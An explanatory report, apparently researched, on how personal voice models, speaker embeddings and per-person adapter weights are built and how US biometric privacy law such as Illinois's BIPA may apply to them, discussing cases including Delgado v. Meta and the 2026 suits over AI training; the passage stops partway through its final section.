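# Personal voice models and per-person weights under biometric privacy law

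## How a model of one person's voice or behaviour is made and stored

A voice model is a computer model that turns written text into speech that sounds like a particular person, even if that person never spoke the words. Synthetic speech is decades old. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) traces the first voices of the assistants Siri and Alexa to a method that joined snippets of recorded speech. Each such voice required tens of hours of recordings from one speaker. Current systems can imitate a new speaker from a few seconds of audio. Some companies also store, for each customer, a small set of trained numbers that makes a general speech system sound like that customer, and the same technique can adapt a text model to one person's writing style. Much of the privacy law that applies to such files predates them, including Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy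 statute and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016. How those laws apply depends largely on what the files contain and what someone can do with them.

### From a recording to new speech

A recording starts out as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 24,000 per second. Five seconds of speech is therefore 120,000 numbers, more than current models handle well, so software first condenses the waveform into acoustic features. These have usually been mel spectrograms, which record how much energy each short frame of the recording has in each of some 80 frequency bands. Many newer systems use audio tokens instead. A compression model called a codec replaces each frame with entries from a fixed codebook, turning speech into a string of symbols that a model can continue much as a language model continues text. According to King's figures,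 five seconds of speech then takes up 250 to 400 frames or tokens, and a decoder can turn good features back into audio that untrained listeners cannot tell from the original.

These features still mix everything together: the words, the room, the mood, the person. A speaker embedding is an attempt to pull out the person. A network called a speaker encoder, which engineers have usually trained to tell thousands of people apart, takes in a clip and puts out a short list of numbers of fixed length. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used an encoder that gives 192 of them. To compare two clips, software treats the two lists *a* and *b* as arrows and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

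cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when they are nearly at right angles. A company that wants to check who is speaking sets a threshold and accepts any pair that scores above it. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at PatientDesk AI, which sells Turkish speech synthesis. On recordings from 13 speakers, with a threshold of 0.45, the check rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs.

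That is a good result for checking whether a speaker is the same person as before, with few speakers to tell apart. Identifying one person among many is harder. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) reports a test with clones of 65 freelance speakers who were absent from a database of professional voice actors. With a general-purpose encoder, roughly half of the clones scored above the match threshold for at least one actor in the database. An embedding also leaves out a good deal. According to King, current encoders mostly capture the physical character of a voice, such as the effect of the vocal tract, and miss accent and habits of intonation. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices are not unique biometric imprints.

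Generation runs in the opposite direction. A front end cleans up the text, expanding "£1.99" into words. An acoustic model then predicts the acoustic features of the sentence, and a waveform generator turns those features into sound. At some point the system also needs to know whose voice to use. That information can come from a speaker embedding, from a clip of the person, or from the model's own parameters. (Voice conversion, a close relative, starts from another person's speech instead of text and changes who seems to be talking.)

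### Fine-tuning, adapters and zero-shot cloning

Before modelling one customer's voice, a developer needs a base model, which is a shared model trained on many people's speech. *PilotTTS* (2026) describes a system trained on about 200,000 hours of audio and presents that amount as modest. The real speech used to train Alania-2 came from YouTube and fell into 19,969 speaker clusters, though synthetic speech made up 90% of the training hours.

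Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on one person's recordings and lets every parameter change, producing a second complete model as large as the first. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with training a small adapter on a single speaker's recordings. Full fine-tuning took so much memory that only two examples fitted into each training step, which may have made training unstable. The adapter's training error fell much more steadily. Full fine-tuning also does not necessarily remove the model's other voices. King notes that Parler, a speech model he helped to develop, still shifted between speaker identities after fine-tuning on one speaker.

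An adapter is a small set of parameters added to a base model. The developer freezes the base model and trains only the adapter, which can be stored in a separate file.

Zero-shot cloning copies a voice without training the model on that person, so the model's weights don't change. The user supplies text and a short clip, often three seconds long, and the model generates speech in the voice from the clip. After the request, the only lasting trace of the speaker is any clip or derived data the provider chose to save.

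### The arithmetic of an adapter

A neural network consists mostly of weight matrices, large tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving those tables alone and training a slim correction beside them. LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation. If W₀ is a frozen matrix and x its input, a layer that would have computed W₀x now computes

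h = W₀x + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices. The size they share, r, is the rank, and the engineer picks it. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. Training on a person's recordings then alters A and B and nothing else.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 parameters. The adapter needs r × (n_in + n_out) parameters, where r is its rank and n_in and n_out are the lengths of the layer's input and output, in the notation of *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). At rank 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or 0.39% of the original. At rank 32, the setting PatientDesk AI uses for its customers' voices, the same matrix would need 262,144, or 1.56%. The adapter's share is larger when the base model is tiny. *Unseen Speaker and Language Adaptation for Lightweight Text-To-Speech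 with Adapters* (2025) uses a different adapter design and adds 200,000 parameters to a model of 2 million, or 10%.

Hu and colleagues made an adapter for GPT-3, a text model that took up 350 gigabytes. The adapter, at rank 4 and applied to only some of the weight matrices, took up 35 megabytes. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies of the model would take up 35 terabytes, while one base model with a hundred adapters would take up about 354 gigabytes. A provider can therefore keep one adapter per customer indefinitely at little storage cost.

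In PatientDesk AI's service, each request names an adapter. Up to eight adapters stay on the graphics processor, and the rest load from storage when needed. The base model processes requests for different people's voices together. Saygili and colleagues tested such mixed batches, and all 60 outputs were closest to the right speaker. They report that the company deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training and computes speaker embeddings in memory without saving them, but keeps the adapter. If an adapter fails, the service uses a zero-shot clone of the same voice, so the company presumably keeps a short reference clip too.

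A provider can keep an adapter as a separate file or merge it into the base model by adding BA to W₀. Running the merged matrix avoids any extra delay, and the provider can subtract BA later to recover the base model. While the two are merged, the person's parameters are spread through the whole model.

These methods don't require audio. LoRA was first a method for text models, and a developer who trains A and B on one person's emails gets a file that pushes a general text model towards her phrasing. Records of what she chose or clicked could similarly be used to train a model of her decisions. A developer can also imitate her writing zero-shot, by putting samples of it into the prompt and asking for more in the same style. Whether the law treats a model of someone's writing like a model of her voice is a separate question.

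### One speaker and four things made from her voice

Suppose a woman called Nora reads aloud for three minutes so that a company can make a model of her voice. Some years earlier, the developer of the company's base model gathered speech from the web, including a podcast on which Nora was a guest. She may have no way of finding this out. King observes that nobody has properly analysed which speakers are in the large public datasets.

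Four things now exist that owe something to Nora's voice.

| | What it holds | Can it identify her? | Can it imitate her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Three minutes of her speech | Yes, for someone who knows her voice, or for software with another sample to compare | Not alone, though it supplies the clip or the training data for a clone |
| Speaker embedding | A short list of numbers, 192 for instance | Yes, given a second embedding from the same encoder that is known to be hers | Not alone, though it can steer a capable speech model |
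| Per-person weights | An adapter fitted to her recordings | Not directly, though speech made with it can be matched to her | Yes, together with the base model; alone it makes no sound |
| Base model | Parameters trained on thousands of voices, hers among them | Not alone | Not on request alone; it needs a clip, an embedding or her adapter |

King states that an embedding, a single vector from a speaker encoder, contains too little information to reconstruct someone's vocal identity, but enough to direct a model that can already produce that person's voice or one like it. The same 192 numbers can therefore be used to recognise a speaker in one program and to help imitate them in another.

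The base model's ability to imitate Nora seems to depend little on whether her voice was in its training data. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) measured how closely F5-TTS, an open zero-shot model, copied ten speakers from its training data and ten from elsewhere. Mean similarity was 0.657 for the first group and 0.668 for the second. The comparison is rough because the groups came from different collections of recordings, but it shows no advantage for voices the model had trained on. King is more doubtful about how far such copying extends. VALL-E, a well-known zero-shot model, could not reproduce Scottish accents from a clip, and he suspects that it can only draw on the range of speech in its training data. The two findings are consistent if a base model needs to train on voices like Nora's but hardly needs hers. For that reason, *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim,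 Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats speaker unlearning, which means changing a model so that it no longer imitates a chosen person, as harder than removing the influence of that person's data.

### How much audio a clone needs, and how close it comes

Research on zero-shot cloning usually uses a three-second clip, but longer clips help up to a point. In tests with four speakers, Saygili and colleagues found that similarity to the real speaker rose from 0.56 with a five-second clip to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With 60 seconds, the output degraded so badly that a speech recogniser got nearly half the characters wrong. Training an adapter took one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes on one graphics processor, and raised mean similarity from 0.65 to 0.77. More audio did not always improve the adapter. One speaker's scored 0.72 with 78 seconds of speech but 0.68 with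 580 seconds, which the developers attributed to how well the recording session matched.

The company's own identity check counts a score of 0.45 as the same person. A clone at 0.65 is well above that, so an ordinary zero-shot clone could be expected to pass. Evidently to prevent this, the check asks the customer to read out a random sentence. The company's speech service refuses to synthesise any sentence currently in use for a check, but this doesn't stop clones from other services.

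Researchers usually compare systems on the Seed-TTS test. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes the test as 1,088 English and 2,020 Chinese pairs, each made up of a reference clip and a new sentence. That paper's system, published in August, scored 0.700 in English and 0.765 in Chinese. *PilotTTS* had reported 0.815 and 0.862 in May. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) compared leading systems in October, and the best English score was 0.772.

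Similarity scores depend on the encoder used, so these can't be read as percentages of a perfect copy. When Barrington and colleagues paired each speaker with the most similar other person in their collection, the average similarity on their encoder was 0.6, which PatientDesk AI would count as a clear match. Encoders also largely ignore accent, so a clone can score well with the wrong accent.

Listening tests measure whether people can tell a clone from the real speaker, which is closer to what matters to most people. Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone 220 speakers from two short recordings each. Listeners who heard a real clip and a cloned clip judged them to be from the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the median listener made the same judgement in 11% of trials. A separate group, asked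 whether single clips were real or artificial, identified the clones only 61% of the time and mistook about a third of the real voices for artificial ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used the same service to clone 40 people from about four minutes of speech each. Their listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

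Both studies tested the clones under easy conditions, which may somewhat overstate how convincing they are. The listeners were hearing strangers, and a sister or a colleague may well be harder to fool. Lavan and her colleagues also removed breaths and background noise from both the real and the cloned recordings, and played only one sentence per voice.

Results also vary by speaker. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports listeners' ratings of how closely six zero-shot models copied queer and transgender speakers and a comparison group. Five of the six were rated significantly higher for one group than for the other, but which group depended on the model. The widest gap was between mean ratings of 39.9 and 58.9. Most of the pairs in *VIPBench* (2026), a collection of 124,876 judgments by 1,290 listeners, involve a blend of two speakers, and for these pairs neither "same" nor "different" is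 a correct answer. A court or regulator deciding whether a synthetic voice is Nora's will have to judge how similar is similar enough.

### Uses, and the kinds of law they meet

The term "voice cloning" probably comes from medicine. King credits it to the speech researcher Junichi Yamagishi and his collaborators, who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, an illness that gradually takes away the ability to speak. People with the disease can record themselves while they still speak clearly, so that a speech device can later use their own voice instead of a stock one. Companies now offer this as a service. Per-person weights can also help a machine recognise one person's speech. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes an adapter that fits Whisper, a general speech recogniser, to the speech of one man, Paulo. The project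 used a mid-sized version of Whisper partly because a personal computer with one consumer graphics card can train an adapter for a model of that size.

Most commercial uses are more mundane, such as narration, dubbing, games and telephone assistants. An actor can license her voice for lines she never records, and a company can correct a sentence without calling her back to the studio. The technical steps are the same for the actor, the patient and a fraudster who has found a clip online.

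Several kinds of law are relevant to models of a person's voice or behaviour. Biometric statutes, especially the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), restrict the collection and storage of certain bodily measurements, and BIPA lets individuals sue. Data protection law, chiefly the GDPR, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Likeness laws protect people against unauthorised use of their voice or image, and some newer ones specifically cover digital replicas (computer-generated imitations of an identifiable person). Fraud law covers deception regardless of the tool used.

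## When a voice becomes a "voiceprint" under US state law

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) in 2008, when companies were testing finger-scan payment in the state's grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. According to the act's opening findings, lawmakers were concerned that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. They listed voiceprints among the measurements to protect but did not define the term. Whether BIPA covers a recording of Nora, an embedding of her voice or an adapter trained on it depends mostly on how courts define "voiceprint".

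### What BIPA protects and requires

BIPA covers "biometric identifiers" and "biometric information". A biometric identifier is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry, and nothing else qualifies. A separate list of exclusions includes photographs, writing samples, written signatures and physical descriptions. Audio recordings appear on neither list. The definition also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and this exclusion may cover recordings that a hospital makes for someone with motor neurone disease.

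Biometric information means any information, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored ...", that is based on a biometric identifier and used to identify an individual. That could include a file of numbers that looks nothing like a voice. Information derived from an excluded item, such as a photograph, does not count.

Section 15 contains the duties:

- **15(a)**: A company in possession of the data must publish a retention policy and follow it. The policy must provide for destroying the data once the original purpose is satisfied, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.
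- **15(b)**: Before collecting or otherwise obtaining the data, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and must receive a written release.
- **15(c)**: A company in possession may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
- **15(d)**: It may not disclose the data without consent, unless the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person asked for, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
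- **15(e)**: It must protect the data with reasonable care for its industry, and at least as well as its other confidential information.

Section 15(c) has no exception for consent. If a court treated an actor's voice model as a biometric identifier, a company that rented the model out could violate the section even if the actor had agreed and received a share of the fee.

Any person aggrieved by a violation of BIPA can sue. A plaintiff can recover $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, for a negligent violation, and $5,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, for an intentional or reckless one. The court can also award lawyers' fees and issue an injunction. Government agencies and financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act are exempt. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta is trying to use the financial exemption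 in a suit over facial data and AI training, arguing that it qualifies because of its financial services subsidiary.

### How many violations

Damages are due for each violation, so awards used to depend heavily on how courts counted violations. In Cothron v. White Castle (2023), a case about employees' fingerprint scans, the Illinois Supreme Court treated every scan as a separate violation. Under that rule, a customer whose voiceprint a telephone assistant had computed on 200 calls could have claimed $200,000 for negligence alone. But according to the National Law Review, the court also held that damages are discretionary and found no sign that the legislature meant to authorise awards that would destroy a business.

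In August 2024 the legislature changed the rule. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation of section 15(b), and the person gets at most one recovery. The customer with 200 calls could claim $1,000. Repeated disclosures to the same recipient also count as one violation.

This limit is narrower than the "per-person" label lawyers often give it, because it also depends on the method of collection and the recipient. A company that took Nora's voice from a podcast and later recorded her reading aloud may have used two methods of collection. If it passed her voiceprint to three contractors, each would be a separate recipient. The new counting rules apply only to sections 15(b) and 15(d).

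On April 1, 2026, in Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, held that the amendment also applies to the many suits already under way when it passed. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages a plaintiff can get, not the standards of liability. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* notes that the federal judges were predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would hold, and that court could still disagree.

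### Three readings of "voiceprint"

The widest reading of "voiceprint" covers any recording of a person's voice, because someone with the right software could recognise her from it. A middle reading covers data that could identify the speaker, even if no one uses it that way. The narrowest covers only data the company has used to identify someone.

The statute's list of identifiers is evidence against treating every voice recording as a "voiceprint". The list puts "voiceprint" beside "scan of hand or face geometry", and a face scan is a measurement, not a picture. If every recording counted, a business would need a written release before it could keep a voicemail. Plaintiffs can answer that the legislature expressly excluded photographs but not recordings. That is rather weak evidence, because the legislature had no need to exclude something the list of identifiers never included.

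The narrowest reading adds words to the statute by requiring that both biometric identifiers and biometric information actually be used to identify someone. The definition of biometric information contains the words "used to identify an individual", but the definition of biometric identifier doesn't. Several federal judges in Illinois have refused to add that requirement. In Carpenter v. McDonald's (2022), a suit over the restaurant chain's voice assistant, the judge held that a company can be liable even if it has never identified anyone, so long as the voiceprint "could be used to identify a plaintiff". These rulings came early in the cases, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

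The middle reading therefore has the most support, but its scope depends on what "could identify" includes. Engineers can turn a clear recording into an embedding with a free speaker encoder. If that extra step counts, the middle reading covers nearly every recording and hardly differs from the widest one. A case against Meta has come closest to settling this question.

### Delgado v. Meta

Natalie Delgado is an Illinois citizen who used Facebook and Messenger to dictate messages, send voice recordings and make audio calls. In August 2023 she sued Meta in federal court in California, for herself and a proposed class of people in Illinois. She alleged that Meta had made voiceprints of them without the notice and written release that BIPA requires.

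Delgado's evidence at that point was indirect. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes a patent Meta applied for in 2016 on identifying social network users by their voices. In one of the patent's examples, a device in Marsha's house picks up the voice of her guest Jan, identifies Jan from her voiceprint and her connection to Marsha, and selects advertisements for both of them. Delgado also pointed to a January 2023 privacy notice in which Meta told users that it may collect "voice recordings which may be used to identify you".

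Judge Susan Illston let the claims about collection and the retention policy proceed. Meta's terms of service specify California law, but she applied Illinois law because California's privacy act does not protect Illinois residents and lets individuals sue only over security breaches. She agreed with the Illinois judges who require only that a "voiceprint" could identify someone. She dismissed the claim under section 15(c) that Meta had profited from Delgado's voiceprint. She held that using biometric data to improve a product does not violate that section unless the company also gives others access to the data, or to a product built around it, in return for something. A company that charges customers to speak through one person's adapter would be much closer to meeting that test. Illston also dismissed a claim about poor security, and Delgado chose not to amend her complaint.

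The parties then disputed what Meta had to reveal. Meta wanted to answer questions only about technology it had "set up" to analyse the voices of Illinois users. It argued that BIPA did not cover a tool that could create new, potentially identifying data from a recording. In the January 2025 *Order Re: Discovery Dispute*, Illston told Meta to answer without that limit and left the legal argument for later.

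Illston addressed this question in May 2026, in a decision that she unsealed on June 25. Meta had asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. It argued that BIPA does not apply to "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. Illston denied the request. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, she wrote that the salient question was not whether Meta had identified Delgado, because "BIPA applies if it could." Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches.

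Meta also argued that no voiceprint exists until a user enrols by formally submitting a voice sample under their name. Illston rejected this as well, since a company can have other ways to identify a speaker, but she declined to "precisely delineate" the point at which a recording becomes a voiceprint. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she found a disputed question of fact about what Meta is able to do. She did not find that Meta had broken the law, and a jury could still decide the question in Meta's favour.

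An account name identifies a user whether or not anybody analyses her voice, so the evidence about accounts is easier to understand as an answer to the argument about enrolment. To recognise an unknown speaker, software needs a known sample for comparison, and a recording stored under a user's name is one. A company with named recordings and a speaker encoder already has what formal enrolment would have given it.

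Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), Meta wanted the appeals court to decide whether a recording is a voiceprint simply because a company has the technical means to convert it into a different type of data that, combined with other data, could identify the speaker. Illston refused in July. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that she believed the appeals court had already supplied the standard in Zellmer v. Meta, a case about faces.

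### Zellmer v. Meta and data that cannot identify

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature analysed faces in new photographs to suggest whom to tag. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) describes how the software found and cropped each face, centred and scaled it, and computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image. The software then compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned on face recognition, and deleted the signature whether or not it found a match.

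The Ninth Circuit rejected the lower court's reason for ruling in Meta's favor, which was that no company could get consent from every stranger in a photograph. BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it covers people who have no relationship with the company. This matters for voice cloning because the person who uploads a clip is often not the person speaking in it.

Meta won anyway, because the judges concluded that face signatures cannot identify anyone. They held that a scan of face geometry, although on the statutory list, is not a biometric identifier unless it can identify a person. They relied on the ordinary meaning of "identifier" and on the other items in the list, each of which they took to be unique to a person. According to the evidence in the case, nobody could reconstruct a face from a face signature, and each signature existed for a tiny fraction of a second.

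Zellmer probably doesn't exclude speaker embeddings from BIPA, at least when a company keeps them, even though they are much the same kind of object as the face signatures it did exclude. Whether a list of numbers can identify someone depends on what else the company has. Facebook made templates only for its users, so it had nothing to match Zellmer's signature with. A company that stores Nora's embedding and compares new callers with it does have something to match. However, the judges wrote more broadly, as if face signatures could never identify anyone, although Facebook computed them in order to match faces with people. Defendants in voice cases will probably quote that language.

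Illston sees no conflict between Zellmer and her own ruling. She thinks both apply the same legal test to different evidence. The Ninth Circuit had praised Hazlitt v. Apple, an Illinois federal decision under which BIPA applies if a company could identify people from their face scans, even if it never does. Her view seems right about whether a company must actually identify anyone, but not quite right about whether one kind of data counts because a company could turn it into another. The Zellmer judges did not have to decide that second question. BIPA expressly excludes photographs, so they had to examine only the face signature made from them. Meta's question about recordings therefore still seems open.

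Illinois courts may not follow either decision. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the Ninth Circuit is not usually considered the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that courts could split. The opinion's assumption that voiceprints are unique is also weak, because the clone-matching test described earlier produced many false matches. Neither Zellmer nor Delgado settles how reliably data must distinguish a person before it counts as identifying her.

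### Possession, and models that stay on a phone

Section 15(b) applies to a company that collects or obtains biometric data, and the other duties apply to one "in possession" of it. In Barnett v. Apple (2022), the Illinois Appellate Court considered the fingerprint and face data that people use to unlock their iPhones. The data stayed on the user's phone, and the user chose whether to turn the feature on and could delete the data at any time. Apple had written the software but held no copy of the data on its servers. The court interpreted possession as control and found that the user had control. It upheld the dismissal of the suit because Apple had neither possessed nor collected the data.

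Apple's Personal Voice feature, designed mainly for people at risk of losing their speech, raises the same question for voice models. A user reads a series of phrases aloud, and her device trains a model that can speak in her voice. Under Barnett's reasoning, Apple would not possess that model even if a court held that per-person weights are a voiceprint. The same would apply to any developer whose software trains an adapter on the customer's device and sends nothing back.

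The protection depends on who controls the file, so it would probably end if the developer kept a copy it could open. Encrypted backup is harder to classify because, if only the user has the key, the developer stores a file it cannot use, and Barnett did not involve data on a company's servers. PatientDesk AI's service is much easier to classify because the company stores its customers' adapters itself, which is control in the ordinary sense.

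Local training may also shift the duties to the person who trains the model. BIPA's definition of a "private entity" includes any individual. A man who downloads an open speech model and trains an adapter on Nora's podcast controls the result, so if the adapter is a voiceprint, he needed her written release. Nora could sue him if she found out who he was.

### The tests applied to Nora's voice

| | Any recording counts | Data that could identify | Data actually used to identify |
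|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Yes | Disputed; depends on whether a company's ability to convert it counts | Only if the company runs speaker recognition on it |
| Speaker embedding | Probably, as a measurement taken from a recording | Yes, if the company has a known sample to compare | Yes in an identity check; no if it only steers a speech model |
| Per-person weights | Unclear, since they are not a recording | Disputed | Probably not |
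| Base model | Unclear | Probably not | No |

The embedding is the strongest candidate for a voiceprint, and Zaluda v. Apple shows how far the argument could extend. The plaintiffs allege that Siri computes "feature vectors" from everything a user says to it, and that these vectors could identify the speaker. Siri computes them to recognise words. In January 2026 Cook County judge Michael Mullen allowed the case to go forward as a class action. He decided that the users' claims have enough in common, but did not rule that the vectors are voiceprints. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) cites pre-certification evidence that Siri has 2.6 to 3.9 million users in Illinois. Even a single $1,000 recovery for each of them would cost Apple $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion.

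A company may still be subject to BIPA even if it deletes an embedding quickly. Section 15(b) applies to collecting or obtaining biometric data and sets no minimum storage period. PatientDesk AI computes embeddings in memory and does not save them, but the embeddings meet even the narrowest test for a voiceprint because it uses them to check who is speaking.

Per-person weights are harder to classify. The argument that they fall outside BIPA begins with their purpose. A company trains an adapter so that a machine can talk like Nora, and the adapter's two thin matrices contain no measurement of her voice that anyone could read off. The other items on the statutory list are features of the body that people scan to recognise someone, and the legislature's findings are about security screening and payments. On this view, a company that trains a model to imitate Nora has not taken her voiceprint,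 any more than an impressionist who learns to imitate her has.

The reply is that the test is what data could be used for, whatever its purpose. Someone who has the adapter and the base model can generate speech in Nora's voice, compute an embedding from it, and compare that with a recording of an unknown speaker. This would probably work, since speech from PatientDesk AI's adapters scored well above the threshold of the company's own identity check. With some models, software could in principle make the comparison more directly, by running the unknown recording through the base model with each customer's adapter in turn and finding which adapter best predicts the sounds. Speaker-recognition systems commonly worked in a similar way when Illinois passed BIPA. They adjusted a shared statistical model of speech to fit each enrolled person, stored the result, and later measured how well it fitted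 a new recording.

The direct method, in which software scores a recording with the adapter, would matter in court because it avoids Meta's objection in Delgado. Generating speech and then computing an embedding creates new data, and a defendant could argue that only the new data identifies anyone. With the direct method, the adapter itself identifies the speaker. If the test is whether data can be used to identify someone, the better argument therefore seems to be that per-person weights are a voiceprint, provided that experts can show that stored adapters reliably tell speakers apart. If a court required that the data actually be used to identify someone, a company that only generates speech would very likely win.

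Nora could also argue that the adapter is biometric information. If the company computed an embedding of her voice while making the adapter, then the adapter is arguably based on a biometric identifier. But biometric information must be "used to identify an individual", and the Ninth Circuit treated those words as a real limit. This argument is therefore unlikely to succeed if the first one fails.

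The base model is the weakest candidate for a voiceprint because it has no separate file for Nora and cannot identify her on its own. Building the model, however, may have involved creating voiceprints. Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* describes nine related suits, filed by Illinois voice professionals in May 2026, alleging that developers derived voiceprints from public recordings to build AI systems.

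### Texas, Washington and California

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act also lists voiceprints without defining them. A company must inform a person and get her consent before capturing her voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) notes that Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under the act. An amendment in force since January 2026 exempts the development and supply of AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A company whose voice model only imitates people therefore has a much better defence in Texas than in Illinois.

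Washington has two relevant statutes. Its 2017 biometric law lists voiceprints as an example of a biometric identifier but covers only data used to identify a specific individual. It also excludes audio recordings and any data generated from them, so few voiceprints, if any, would qualify. Before enrolling an identifier in a commercial database, a company must give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The My Health My Data Act of 2023 is much broader and defines biometric data to include voice recordings from which someone could extract a template that identifies the speaker. This is close to the position Meta opposes in Delgado. The act requires consent to collect more of this data than a requested service needs, and individuals can sue under the state's consumer protection law if they can show injury to their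 business or property.

A recent California case shows how much the right to sue matters in practice. A resident claimed, much as Delgado had, that Meta had collected his voiceprint when he used Messenger. He sued under an anti-hacking law (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026). In September 2026 the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, 2026). Under BIPA, Meta would have needed a written release that specifically covered his voiceprint.

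## Whether training puts voiceprints inside a model's weights

Natalie Delgado sent her voice to Meta by using its apps, but the plaintiffs in nine newer Illinois cases did not send theirs to the companies they are suing. These journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators believe the companies gathered their published recordings to train speech models. They argue that training made a voiceprint from each recording and left it in the finished model. If a court agreed, BIPA would apply to the base model, which otherwise looks like the weakest candidate for a voiceprint.

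### The nine suits

The law firm Loevy & Loevy filed the suits in Chicago's federal court between May 11 and May 13, 2026. *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) lists the defendants as Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google and its parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs include the retired Chicago television journalists Carol Marin and Phil Rogers, the podcasters Robin Amer, Alison Flowers and Yohance Lacour, and the audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif. All seven are suing most of the companies, but Flowers is not part of the Amazon and Apple cases, according to Common Dreams.

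The suits make similar allegations about different products. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists Gemini Live, YouTube's automatic dubbing and Google Assistant among the products in the Google case. In the Meta case, Loevy names the speech systems Voicebox, MMS and SeamlessM4T, all released in 2023.

Amer v. Eleven Labs is the clearest example because synthetic voices are ElevenLabs' main business. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) describes a company worth about $11 billion whose service can clone a voice from thirty seconds of audio. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose voice was recorded in Illinois and whose voiceprint ElevenLabs obtained from those recordings while developing or running its models. The proposed class extends well beyond professionals to podcast guests, witnesses and people who phoned in to radio programmes.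 Nora would belong to the class if she recorded her podcast appearance in Illinois and ElevenLabs extracted a voiceprint from the recording.

### The argument and what it assumes

The plaintiffs' BIPA case against ElevenLabs has four steps:

1. Training extracts a voiceprint from each recording.
2. The voiceprint ends up in the model's parameters.
3. A company that holds, sells or shares the model therefore possesses, profits from or discloses the voiceprint.
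4. ElevenLabs did this without a written release.

All four steps assume that ElevenLabs trained on the plaintiffs' recordings, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Loevy & Loevy found no public list of its training sources, so the plaintiffs make this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. They point out that their long, clean recordings of one speaker are good training material and were online under their names for years before ElevenLabs launched in January 2023. They also cite Vacker v. Eleven Labs, an earlier suit in which two voice actors alleged that the company had made default voices from their audiobooks. ElevenLabs settled that case, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

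This evidence makes it plausible that ElevenLabs used recordings like these, but it gives much less reason to think the company used any particular person's recordings. A narrator with two hundred audiobooks on sale is a more likely source than a guest on one podcast. Law360 reports that Meta is making a similar objection about faces in a suit over AI training on Facebook and Instagram photographs, arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show their own photos were used.

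### Whether training extracts a voiceprint

A developer trains a speech model by repeatedly giving it a transcript and some indication of whose voice to use. The model predicts the acoustic features of the real recording, and software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. To switch between voices, the model has to learn how they differ. According to Loevy & Loevy, training therefore "necessarily extracts" data about each speaker. They list four forms the data might take: speaker embeddings, a speaker encoder that computes embeddings on demand, a general map of how voices vary, and information spread across the parameters.

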